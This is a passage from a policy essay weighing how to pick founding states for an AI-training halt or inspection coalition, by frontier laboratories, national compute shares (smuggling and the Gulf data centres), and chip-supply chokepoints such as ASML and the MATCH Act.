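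Britain's claim is weaker because DeepMind trains on Google's chips, and most of Google's data centres are in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and that DeepMind used a little under half of it. The British government could order the London staff to stop work, which would hurt Google badly, but Google could carry on with its American staff and chips. The American government could stop Google from using either. Britain could also require DeepMind to open its London offices and records to inspectors, which would be of some use to a coalition that sets safety standards but of much less use to one that wants a halt.

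Mistral is easier to place by headquarters, which are in Paris, but its ownership is mixed. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of the company and became its largest shareholder. The Dutch government has no say over what Mistral trains, so the stake doesn't make Mistral Dutch in any useful sense. The French government also lacks the say a home government usually has, because the European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. A coalition that wanted authority over Mistral's training would have a good reason to invite the EU as well as France, or even instead of it. Mistral released its Large 4 model in October 2026, but American companies still held nearly all of the top places in Artificial Analysis' index that December.

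South Korea has the clearest national claim of the five states. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build Korean models with public support, planning to drop the weakest in stages. The goal was to reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, which is itself a relative test. The ministry also wanted the models to be the teams' own work. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by the internet company Naver, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen models. LG, whose team was also among those chosen, made four of South Korea's five notable models in 2025. The developers are based and owned in South Korea and fall under its legal power, but no Korean model is on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

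The Emirati laboratories are even more clearly state-owned. The Technology Innovation Institute is a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is a state university. They often rely on foreign technology. The institute trained Falcon 180B, its largest model of 2023, on Amazon's cloud. Based on the model's published size and training data, the run took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of the European threshold. The university built K2 Think, from 2025, on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If a coalition counted K2 Think as an Emirati frontier model, any state could qualify by downloading a strong model and improving it a little. The rule should therefore count only models that a developer has trained from scratch.

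Canada's claim under this test depends on Cohere, a company in Toronto that sells language models to businesses. In 2024 the Canadian government promised Cohere up to C$240 million to secure computing power in Canada, with the American company CoreWeave running the data centre. Canada could easily regulate Cohere, but Cohere has no model on Epoch AI's list either. Canada's best claim to a founding place is its researchers, and this test doesn't count them.

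Legal power over a laboratory is the criterion that best fits the coalition's purposes. A coalition that wants to halt or inspect training needs governments that can order a company to stop and send inspectors into its buildings. Headquarters and place of training matter because they usually give a government that power. Ownership matters when a government can give the owner orders, as with Google, but hardly matters when the owner is a minority shareholder. Two governments may have power over the same laboratory, as with DeepMind, and a treaty could admit both, but it would be harder to justify giving each a full vote because of one laboratory.

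### Could these governments stop the training?

The argument for the frontier-laboratory test is that the states it selects could act directly. A few companies conduct the largest training runs, and their governments know who they are and could use a law or an order to stop them or open them to inspection. No other group of states could do this so quickly.

Inspectors would need a list of large data centres as well as a list of laboratories, because much of the world's computing power is outside the frontier laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of the rest was in small or scattered data centres, but some could support a large training run by a company that nobody was watching. Computing power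 also changes hands quickly. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips.

A more common objection is that open weights can give a state without a laboratory capabilities only months behind the frontier. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough chips can run and modify the model, and the company's government can't recall it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not stop it.

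This objection is strong if the coalition wants to control who can use dangerous models, but much weaker if it wants to halt development. Publishing a model spreads what its developer has already achieved, but someone still has to train the next one. If the American and Chinese developers stopped, states that rely on their open models would stay roughly where they were until they learned to train better ones themselves. The test therefore identifies the governments that can prevent the next model, though no membership rule can recall models already published.

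Copying works in a similar way. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. 祁 writes that American companies are now trying to prevent distillation, which would force followers to depend more on their own chips, data and methods. The more a developer relies on copying, the more it slows down when the leaders do. It is uncertain how much the Chinese companies rely on it. MIRI's estimate that one of them would catch up about six months after an American pause assumes they can do a good deal on their own, and a coalition would be rash to leave China out in the hope that they can't.

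Laboratories can also move to another country. A frontier developer would find it hard to escape the US government's control by moving, because it would still need thousands of chips, and most of those are in the United States or belong to American companies. Governments may also try to keep control of companies that leave. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but when Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry opened a review of the deal.

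Losing one company would matter little to the United States or China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China that take turns leading. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but China would still qualify if any one of them failed or left. France depends on Mistral alone, and Canada on Cohere. Either country could lose its company to a foreign buyer, as Britain lost DeepMind to Google, even if nobody moved abroad.

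## Holding the compute stock as the test, and the case of the Gulf states

The compute-stock test admits a state whose AI chips make up a large enough share of the world's total. Chips are in one way a better basis for membership than laboratories, because a few companies design nearly all of them and analysts can estimate where they went without judging anyone's models. Deciding which state the chips belong to is harder. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a data centre complex that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Nvidia needs a licence from the US government to supply it. A treaty that credited a state with every chip it "hosts, owns or controls" would count these chips for both the UAE and the United States.

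So the drafters would have to choose whether to count chips located in a country, chips its companies own, chips in data centres its companies run, or chips its government can cut off by law.

### Where the chips are

One way to find chips is to list the large computing clusters that are publicly known. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected about 500 of them from company announcements, existing rankings and web searches, and added up their speeds. A cluster had to be on a single campus and at least 1 percent as fast as the fastest one of its time. By this count, the United States had about 75 percent of the combined speed in March 2025 and China 15 percent.

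The list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues think it is broadly representative, but it depends on what owners publish, so the result can change considerably between versions of the data. The Federal Reserve (2025) used Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025 and put China at 14 percent. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) used a later download of the same database, covering the period up to the same month. The numbers behind its chart, in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026), work out at about 18 percent for China and 69 percent for the United States. Presumably Epoch AI had found more Chinese clusters in the meantime. Even so, the Federal Reserve's economists call the Chinese figure a lower bound.

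Epoch AI's newer estimate, from October 2026, is based on trade records. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*, so most of them cross a border on their way to a data centre and leave a customs record. Epoch AI then adds the chips that China makes for itself. The 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China come from this estimate and cover all the computing power added since 2022. The American share is still rising, and the United States accounted for 78 percent of the computing power that countries acquired in the first half of 2026.

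Trade records cover far more chips than a list of known clusters does, but customs codes are a poor fit for AI hardware. De Soyres and colleagues point out that graphics processors often travel inside servers. American imports under the code for processors are therefore far below what Nvidia's production would suggest. Countries also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of AI-related shipments from Taiwan to the United States, but the Americans put most of it under one code and the Taiwanese spread it over three. Mexico imports parts from Taiwan and assembles them into servers for the American market, so an analyst also has to avoid counting the same chips twice.

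Export records can also omit chips that have left a country. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Anyone relying on the Malaysian figures would place the unrecorded servers in Malaysia.

Even a perfect count of where chips are located would not show who uses them. Many large clusters are open to customers anywhere through cloud services, so a Chinese company can train a model in a Malaysian data centre without moving any chips to China.

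### Whose companies own them

To estimate ownership, Epoch AI starts with the sales of five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It then divides the chips among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own work on large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of all Chinese companies combined at just over 5 percent, less than that of any one of the top American companies.

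The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent. The totals also omit chips from smaller designers, and they include chips that buyers have received but may not yet have installed. Better data could close some of these gaps. A more serious problem is that the totals assign chips to countries by who owns them, regardless of where they are. If Microsoft puts its own chips in Abu Dhabi, they count as American, although the Emirati government could cut off their electricity.

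Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find the same split across the whole AI industry. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine positions in the paper's map of the supply chain, but production on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam shows the reverse pattern, with one position through its companies and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link is enough by itself to put a government in control.

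### Who runs the data centres

Counting compute by operator is appealing because the company that runs a data centre can shut a customer out within minutes. It is also the hardest count to carry out, because Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks ownership and explicitly not use, and outsiders can rarely read the leases that would show who uses the chips.

Researchers therefore work site by site. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in* (Liang, 2026) describes an Epoch AI set of more than 60 very large AI data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026. Their combined capacity was about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. Three of the sites were in China. Satellite pictures can show details such as how much cooling equipment a site has and whether it is working, but they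 can't show who has administrative control of the computers. A survey of the largest sites also leaves out the remaining three-quarters or so of the world's AI computing power.

### Who can cut them off

Legal control is closest to what most coalitions need. A government can order a data centre on its territory to close, order its own companies to stop running one abroad, or refuse to license the export of more chips. But several governments may have power over the same chip, and the national shares would then add up to more than 100 percent.

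Refusing a licence leaves a country's existing chips running, but its share of the world's computing power shrinks as the total grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily at that rate, the total stock does too, so the chips that existed a year ago make up 1/2.5, or 40 percent, of today's total. A country that held 15 percent of the total and then received no chips for a year would end up with 6 percent, even if every chip it had was still running.

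An estimate of legal control can easily be too high, because export bans don't stop all smuggling. American policymakers have become interested in location verification, a set of methods for establishing where a chip is, which Tavenner discusses in *Should We Track AI Chips?* These methods would make diversion easier to detect, but they would not by themselves let Washington turn off a chip in another country.

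### China's share under different measures

| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known clusters, by location (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Known clusters, by location, later version of the data (Federal Reserve) | July 2025 | 69% | 18% |
| Computing power added since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
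| Computing power owned by companies (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies | just over 5% |

The two estimates in China's column, 15 percent and 10 percent, are not directly comparable. The world's stock roughly tripled between March 2025 and the middle of 2026, so they are shares of quite different totals. One estimate also covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, while the other covers most of it. Some of the fall is probably real, since Epoch AI also finds that China's share by ownership has decreased over time, but it is impossible to tell how much from these figures.

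The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of measure. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are slower models. Measuring by electricity also raises China's share, since Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership data and finds that China has about 5 percent of the world's computing power in H100-equivalents but 11.5 percent in gigawatts. A treaty with a threshold of 10 percent would therefore admit or exclude China depending on whether its drafters wrote "chips", "operations per second" or "gigawatts". I expect Beijing would see this choice as more than a technical detail, and the founders should too.

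### Smuggled chips

Smuggling accounts for part of the gap between the 5 percent and the 10 percent. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate combines two methods, described in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The first estimates how many chips left the legal market. Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the total for possibly false or overstated allegations, and then scaled it up for undetected cases. This method gives a median of about 530,000. The second estimates sales on the black market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, and gives a median of about 700,000.

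The agreement between the two is reassuring, but both rest on less evidence than they appear to. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversions. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, whereas Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI also has to guess what fraction of smuggling is discovered, and its guess ranges from 10 to 80 percent. Two earlier estimates gave similar totals, but they are not independent checks, because the newer one built on the older, from which Epoch AI also borrowed part of its method.

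The median estimate would be about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Adding it to the chips recorded as owned by Chinese companies raises China's share from just over 5 percent to a little over 8, and the full range of estimates gives roughly 7 to 13 percent. These percentages imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reported. A coalition that used recorded ownership could therefore miss more than half of China's stock. If it imposed duties on members above a certain size, it would also give states a reason to hide chips.

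### What one site in Inner Mongolia adds

National shares don't show whether a country's chips are together in one place, which matters for a large training run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the best documented in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computers. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

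Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the site's growth mainly from satellite images. Cars parked outside and blurred fan blades on the cooling towers helped show that a building was running. The site had about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028, which would still be only an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. The calculation assumes the buildings are about 76 percent full, a figure reported for the whole district, so it could be off by a fair amount, but not plausibly by the factor of 14 that now separates the two sites.

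Horinger is weak evidence about China's total compute, because China may have spread its chips over many smaller sites. It is a much simpler case than Abu Dhabi on the question of control. Huawei makes the chips, owns them and keeps them on Chinese soil, so the site is Chinese under all four measures. Washington could restrict the foreign components of the next generation of chips, but it couldn't close the site.

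### How the United Arab Emirates came second in the world

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the UAE second with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, behind the United States with 39.7 million. Saudi Arabia is third with 7.2 million, and China is seventh with 400,000, a third of India's total. If these figures were right, the compute-stock test would produce a founding coalition of the United States, the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

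TRG Datacenters' figures can't be right, because the one for the UAE alone is larger than the whole world's compute stock at the end of 2025. TRG also credits the UAE with about 188,000 chips. Each would have to be as fast as 123 H100s to reach that figure, but Nvidia's newest chips of 2025 were each equivalent to about two and a half.

The likely explanation is that TRG Datacenters added up every cluster in Epoch AI's database, including the ones that existed only as announcements. The Federal Reserve's table, which draws on the same database, keeps built and planned capacity apart. It gives speeds in 16-bit operations, of which an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ per second, so the figures convert easily into millions of H100-equivalents:

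| | Built by July 2025 | Planned by end of 2026 | Planned by end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1.4 | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| European Union | 0.08 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| All other countries except China | 0.2 | 1.3 | 32.3 |

The American total for 2030 is within 3 percent of the American total in TRG Datacenters' ranking, and about 28 times the number of American chips in known clusters in July 2025. The UAE and all other countries outside the United States, China and the EU had a combined 200,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters. Known clusters are a small part of the total, but even if they were only a tenth of it, these countries together would have had about 2 million, not the 23 million that the ranking gives to the UAE alone.

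Most of the planned capacity is also due late. Of the 32.3 million H100-equivalents planned outside the United States, the EU and China, about 21.7 million appear only in 2030. A few very large projects can produce a number like that, and one of them is a campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to reach 5 gigawatts. De Soyres and colleagues caution that the planned capacity is not a forecast.

If the UAE did build all 5 gigawatts, the campus would equal a sixth of the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centres that existed worldwide at the beginning of 2026, but only 1.4 percent of the roughly 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031. The ranking in effect compares the UAE's capacity in 2030 with China's in 2025. India has also announced 5 gigawatts in very large projects, South Korea 4 and Saudi Arabia 3.5, so the UAE might not lead even this group. Europe has a better claim to third place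 if the coalition counts it as one member, because it has about 5 percent of the world's computing power now and a similar share in the 2031 forecast.

### What the Gulf states host and what they control

The UAE's compute stock is a mix of arrangements, each of which gives the government a different amount of power. Microsoft's is the simplest. In November 2025 it disclosed that it had American licences to bring the equivalent of 81,900 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into the country, or roughly 26,000 H100-equivalents. These chips are Emirati only by location, because Microsoft, an American company, owns and runs them and uses them to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

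Stargate UAE gives the host state a larger role. G42 is building it as the first gigawatt of the 5-gigawatt campus, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI is to be an operator and the main customer. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, so the government has influence over the owner as well as the land. Emirati developers may use some of the capacity for their own models, but they are not the reason the project is so large.

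The Saudi state is more directly involved. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models. Humain planned to start with sites in Riyadh and Dammam of up to 100 megawatts each, and to reach 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. Its largest announced customer is xAI, for which it agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre. Counting compute by ownership would therefore credit the Saudi government with more per chip than the Emirati government gets from its arrangement with Microsoft, though both governments would mainly be hosting chips that American developers use.

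Qatar has much less compute. Its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, which announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield in December 2025. The venture is money and an intention to build, which a test of existing compute doesn't count. Qatar would pass such a test only if the threshold were so low that dozens of other states passed too.

All three countries depend on Washington for more chips, because American rules have required a licence to sell them advanced AI processors since 2023. A preliminary deal in May 2025 would reportedly have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. That November, the Commerce Department authorised far fewer, up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, on condition that both companies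 met strict security and reporting requirements. Each allotment comes to nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Horinger and about 0.4 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

Washington has also used its position to influence whom these companies work with. G42 agreed to strip Huawei equipment from its systems around the time that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Licence terms can also change quickly. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules, and it lifted the restriction three months later.

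Suppose that a founding coalition wanted to stop a training run at Stargate UAE. The Emirati government could cut the power or send in the police. It could also let inspectors into the building, which no American official can do without its consent. The American government could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop operating the site, wherever their staff were. Either government could act alone, much as the British and American governments both have some power over Google DeepMind. But OpenAI could move the run to Texas if the UAE closed the site, whereas it would have no such option if the United States ordered it to stop. The UAE would then be left with chips that it could perhaps seize but could not replace.

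### What the war with Iran did

A chip's location also exposes it to risks that no treaty governs, including military attack. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran struck back at targets around the Gulf. Amazon reported that drones directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain. These were ordinary cloud facilities, but a giant training cluster is a larger target and at least as hard to protect.

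The effect on investment is less certain. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow the building of data centres and disrupt the flow of Gulf money into AI, but probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of computing power. This matters for membership because, if developers can keep building elsewhere while the Gulf is unavailable for a time, the Gulf states are useful to the industry but not indispensable.

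The war also weakens the case for hosting a shared project in the region. Partners who put their chips in Abu Dhabi would depend on Emirati consent, American licences and Iranian restraint. The danger is smaller for a coalition that only wants to inspect, though air raids would still interrupt inspections.

### Whether to admit them

Energy is the first thing that the Gulf states offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the American lead in computing as fragile, because power grids, permits and local opposition increasingly limit construction at home, while Gulf governments promise developers both electricity and capital. The capital is already inside the industry. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the first investors in OpenAI's Stargate programme in the United States, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has put money into Anthropic. A joint frontier project that had to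 find $20 billion for a single cluster would want to talk to both. (The same Carnegie paper, *The Compute Coalition* by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, addresses its advice to democracies, which none of these states is. A coalition that made democracy a condition would have settled the matter before counting any chips.)

Inspection is a better reason than money to admit the Gulf states. Enforcing a halt on frontier training, or a standard for every large run, requires inspecting every large data centre, and only the host government can guarantee entry. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia had records of what it had shipped, but someone had to count the processors on the premises to establish that tens of thousands were missing. If the Gulf becomes one of the few places outside the United States and China with gigawatt sites, a coalition without legal access to them would have a serious gap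 in its inspections. The UAE and Qatar have already joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, so Washington evidently sees some value in having them as partners.

However, a coalition that includes the United States could get most of what it wants without giving the Gulf states any say. Washington can write inspection into the chip licences, as it already does with security and reporting requirements. Belfield's chip agreement would not need the Gulf states' consent either. If they refused, they would have few alternatives. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory, so Chinese chips could not fill a 5-gigawatt campus for years. Members that qualify through US-licensed chips may also find it difficult to vote against the United States, which could in effect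 create founders by issuing licences and remove them by withholding renewals.

I find the second side more persuasive on founding seats, but the first more persuasive on whether these states should sign the agreement at all. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has anywhere near the share of built capacity that would make it a leading state, and most of what they are building will serve American companies. But licence conditions last only as long as an American administration wants them to, and a middle-power coalition without the United States couldn't impose them. MIRI's draft already lets such states join as parties that accept inspection but have no seat on the council, though a government that is providing the land, the power and much of the money may not think that is enough.

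The objection about revocable access also applies to Britain, France, Japan and Canada, which run their AI on American processors, even if Washington currently makes these easier for them to buy than for the Gulf states. If a chip doesn't count towards a state's stock when another government could withhold its replacement, these four states lose most of their holdings too, as does the United States, which relies on Taiwan and the Netherlands for its own chips.

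## Control of chip chokepoints as the test: the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

The United States controls how many chips reach Abu Dhabi through export licences, but Nvidia could not make those chips without Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory. Under the chokepoint test, this dependence gives the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea a claim to membership.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman supplied the theory in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. They observed that global networks of finance, data and production tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange payments abroad. American officials used its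 records to trace terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman stress that to exploit a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies through which it can give the hub orders.

For a treaty, the rough definition of a chokepoint has to become four stricter conditions:

- Few suppliers can perform the step, and if the candidate state's companies stopped, the others could not make up the loss.
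- Buyers have no near substitute, meaning another product or method that would give them most of the same performance.
- A new supplier with plenty of money would still need years to catch up.
- The government can stop the sale under its own law, whether or not the company agrees.

### Why market share is not enough

Until early 2022 Ukraine produced about half of the world's semiconductor-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers of many lithography machines. Its two main producers stopped work when Russia invaded. Neon prices rose many times over, but chipmakers kept their factories running because they had stocks, learned to use less and bought more from China. A test based on market share would have counted Ukraine as an AI power before the war, even though chipmakers could manage without its neon.

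A small calculation shows what market share leaves out. Let s be a state's share of world output, c the extra output that other suppliers could add within a year, and a the share of output that AI chipmakers need. If AI chipmakers can outbid all other buyers, they run short only when

1 − s + c < a.

Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, and all chipmaking uses perhaps a quarter. If Qatar stopped producing it, about two-thirds of the supply would remain even if nobody else produced more. Chipmakers could still get what they needed by paying a high price, which would leave less helium for hospital scanners and party balloons.

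High-bandwidth memory gives the opposite result, because it has few buyers outside AI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four leading American designers of AI chips took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025, and the three manufacturers have effectively sold out. So a is close to 1 and c is close to 0. South Korean companies make roughly four-fifths of this memory, and losing their output would cut the supply for AI by about the same share. In contrast, the four designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could still outbid phone makers for more.

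The formula overstates how easily buyers can switch suppliers. Chip factories have to test a new supplier's material before using it, which can take months, and long contracts may already commit the remaining supply to other buyers.

### The Dutch machines

The Netherlands meets the first three conditions about as clearly as any state could. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and mirrors direct the resulting light onto the wafer. The Dutch company ASML needed about two decades to turn this process into a product, and its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon gave up.

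The Netherlands also has the law needed to control these exports. In 2019, after American officials had lobbied against an EUV sale to China, the Dutch government let the licence for it lapse. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In 2023 the Dutch government began to require licences for some of ASML's older machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light (DUV). That October the United States applied its own rules to two models that the Dutch had not restricted. Eleven months later the Dutch government required licences for those two models, so that ASML would apply to it instead of to the American government. This probably made little difference to Chinese factories, but the Dutch government evidently wanted to make the decision itself.

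The refusal to sell EUV machines has held China back only gradually. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, now fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the Taiwanese process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade. Withdrawing maintenance would work much faster, probably within months, since lithography machines need spare parts and regular servicing by ASML's engineers.

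Losing Chinese customers would hurt ASML less than it once would have. China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 but should provide only about 20 percent in 2026, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. ASML's sales were a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate 20 percent would be about €9 billion a year.

The Dutch government also has to consider retaliation. In the autumn of 2025 it took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Within weeks European carmakers were warning of stoppages, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. A state with a much stronger chokepoint than its opponent can still give way first if the opponent's takes effect sooner.

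### American law inside a Dutch machine

ASML assembles its EUV machines in Veldhoven, but the technology for the light source comes from a San Diego company that it bought in 2013. The mirrors and the laser come from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. (Nobody else makes these parts to the required standard, so a strict reading of the four conditions would admit Germany too.)

The American parts and know-how in the machine give Washington a legal basis for controlling exports of the whole machine. A country's export law normally covers goods that leave its territory, but the US foreign direct product rule also covers goods made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or if the factory's main equipment was made with them. In 2020 Washington used this rule to stop TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, from producing chips for Huawei. A separate rule covers foreign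 goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25 percent.

US Congress' *MATCH Act* (2026), a pending bill, would use both rules against allied toolmakers. Under the heading "Identifying Chokepoints", the version that House members introduced in April would give American officials 60 days to list the equipment and the Chinese factories concerned. Meanwhile, they would press allied governments to refuse licences for selling this equipment to China or servicing it at those factories. If an ally had not done so after 150 days, the United States would impose the controls itself. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally taking verifiable steps to comply.

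The bill would lower the 25 percent threshold to anything above zero. It would even cover a foreign machine because it contains a computer chip, presumably one designed or made with American technology, and almost every modern machine contains such a chip. Instead of claiming jurisdiction over the machine, officials could restrict what ASML may do with essential American components. "Servicing" includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

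ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that if ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron ignored such an order, the United States could in theory fine them, seize their assets and cut them off from American technology. Washington used to adopt stricter controls first and give the Dutch and Japanese time to follow. According to the newsletter, the bill reflects a view in Congress that they have had long enough.

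The bill's definitions are its most useful part for anyone drafting a membership rule, because they come close to a written chokepoint test. The bill covers equipment that no adversary country makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. An "allied supplier country" is any country that produces such equipment and is not listed as an adversary. That clearly includes the Netherlands and Japan, and probably Germany and South Korea. The definition does not depend on how many suppliers there are or whether their governments have any power over them. It also uses China's abilities on the day of enactment, so later Chinese progress would not by itself remove a machine from the bill's coverage, although the law would expire after five years. Countries that meet the definition would have duties under the law but no vote.

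By early December 2026 supporters were trying to attach the bill to the yearly defence act, which Congress hoped to pass before the holidays. The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", and Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Members of parliament wrote to American lawmakers (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress.

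The MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, nearly all that it now earns in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, cites a lower estimate from JPMorgan, a loss of 10 percent of ASML's expected 2028 revenue.

### The Hague and Brussels

A Dutch signature on an AI treaty would cover only part of what the coalition might want, because the European Union controls trade policy in general, including tariffs and most retaliation against foreign trade measures. The EU also has a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and its members must require licences for exporting them. But each national government decides on the licences and may add goods for reasons of public security, which is how the Netherlands adopted its 2023 controls.

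The Dutch government could promise to refuse an export licence, and the European Commission could propose a tariff on a country that broke the treaty, but neither could do both. A coalition that wanted both measures would need both signatures, and it would have to decide whether the two signatories shared one vote or had one each.

The dispute over the MATCH Act has followed this division. The Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, but Sjoerdsma took the matter to Brussels. Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026) reports that he felt supported by the large member states and by Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, who said that allies must agree on export controls through consultation. According to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026), the Commission is also preparing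 in case talks fail. Since 2023 the EU has had an "anti-coercion instrument" that lets it restrict trade with a country that puts economic pressure on a member. EU support gives the Netherlands much more weight than it would have alone, but Dutch ministers cannot use the instrument by themselves.

### Japan's materials and tools

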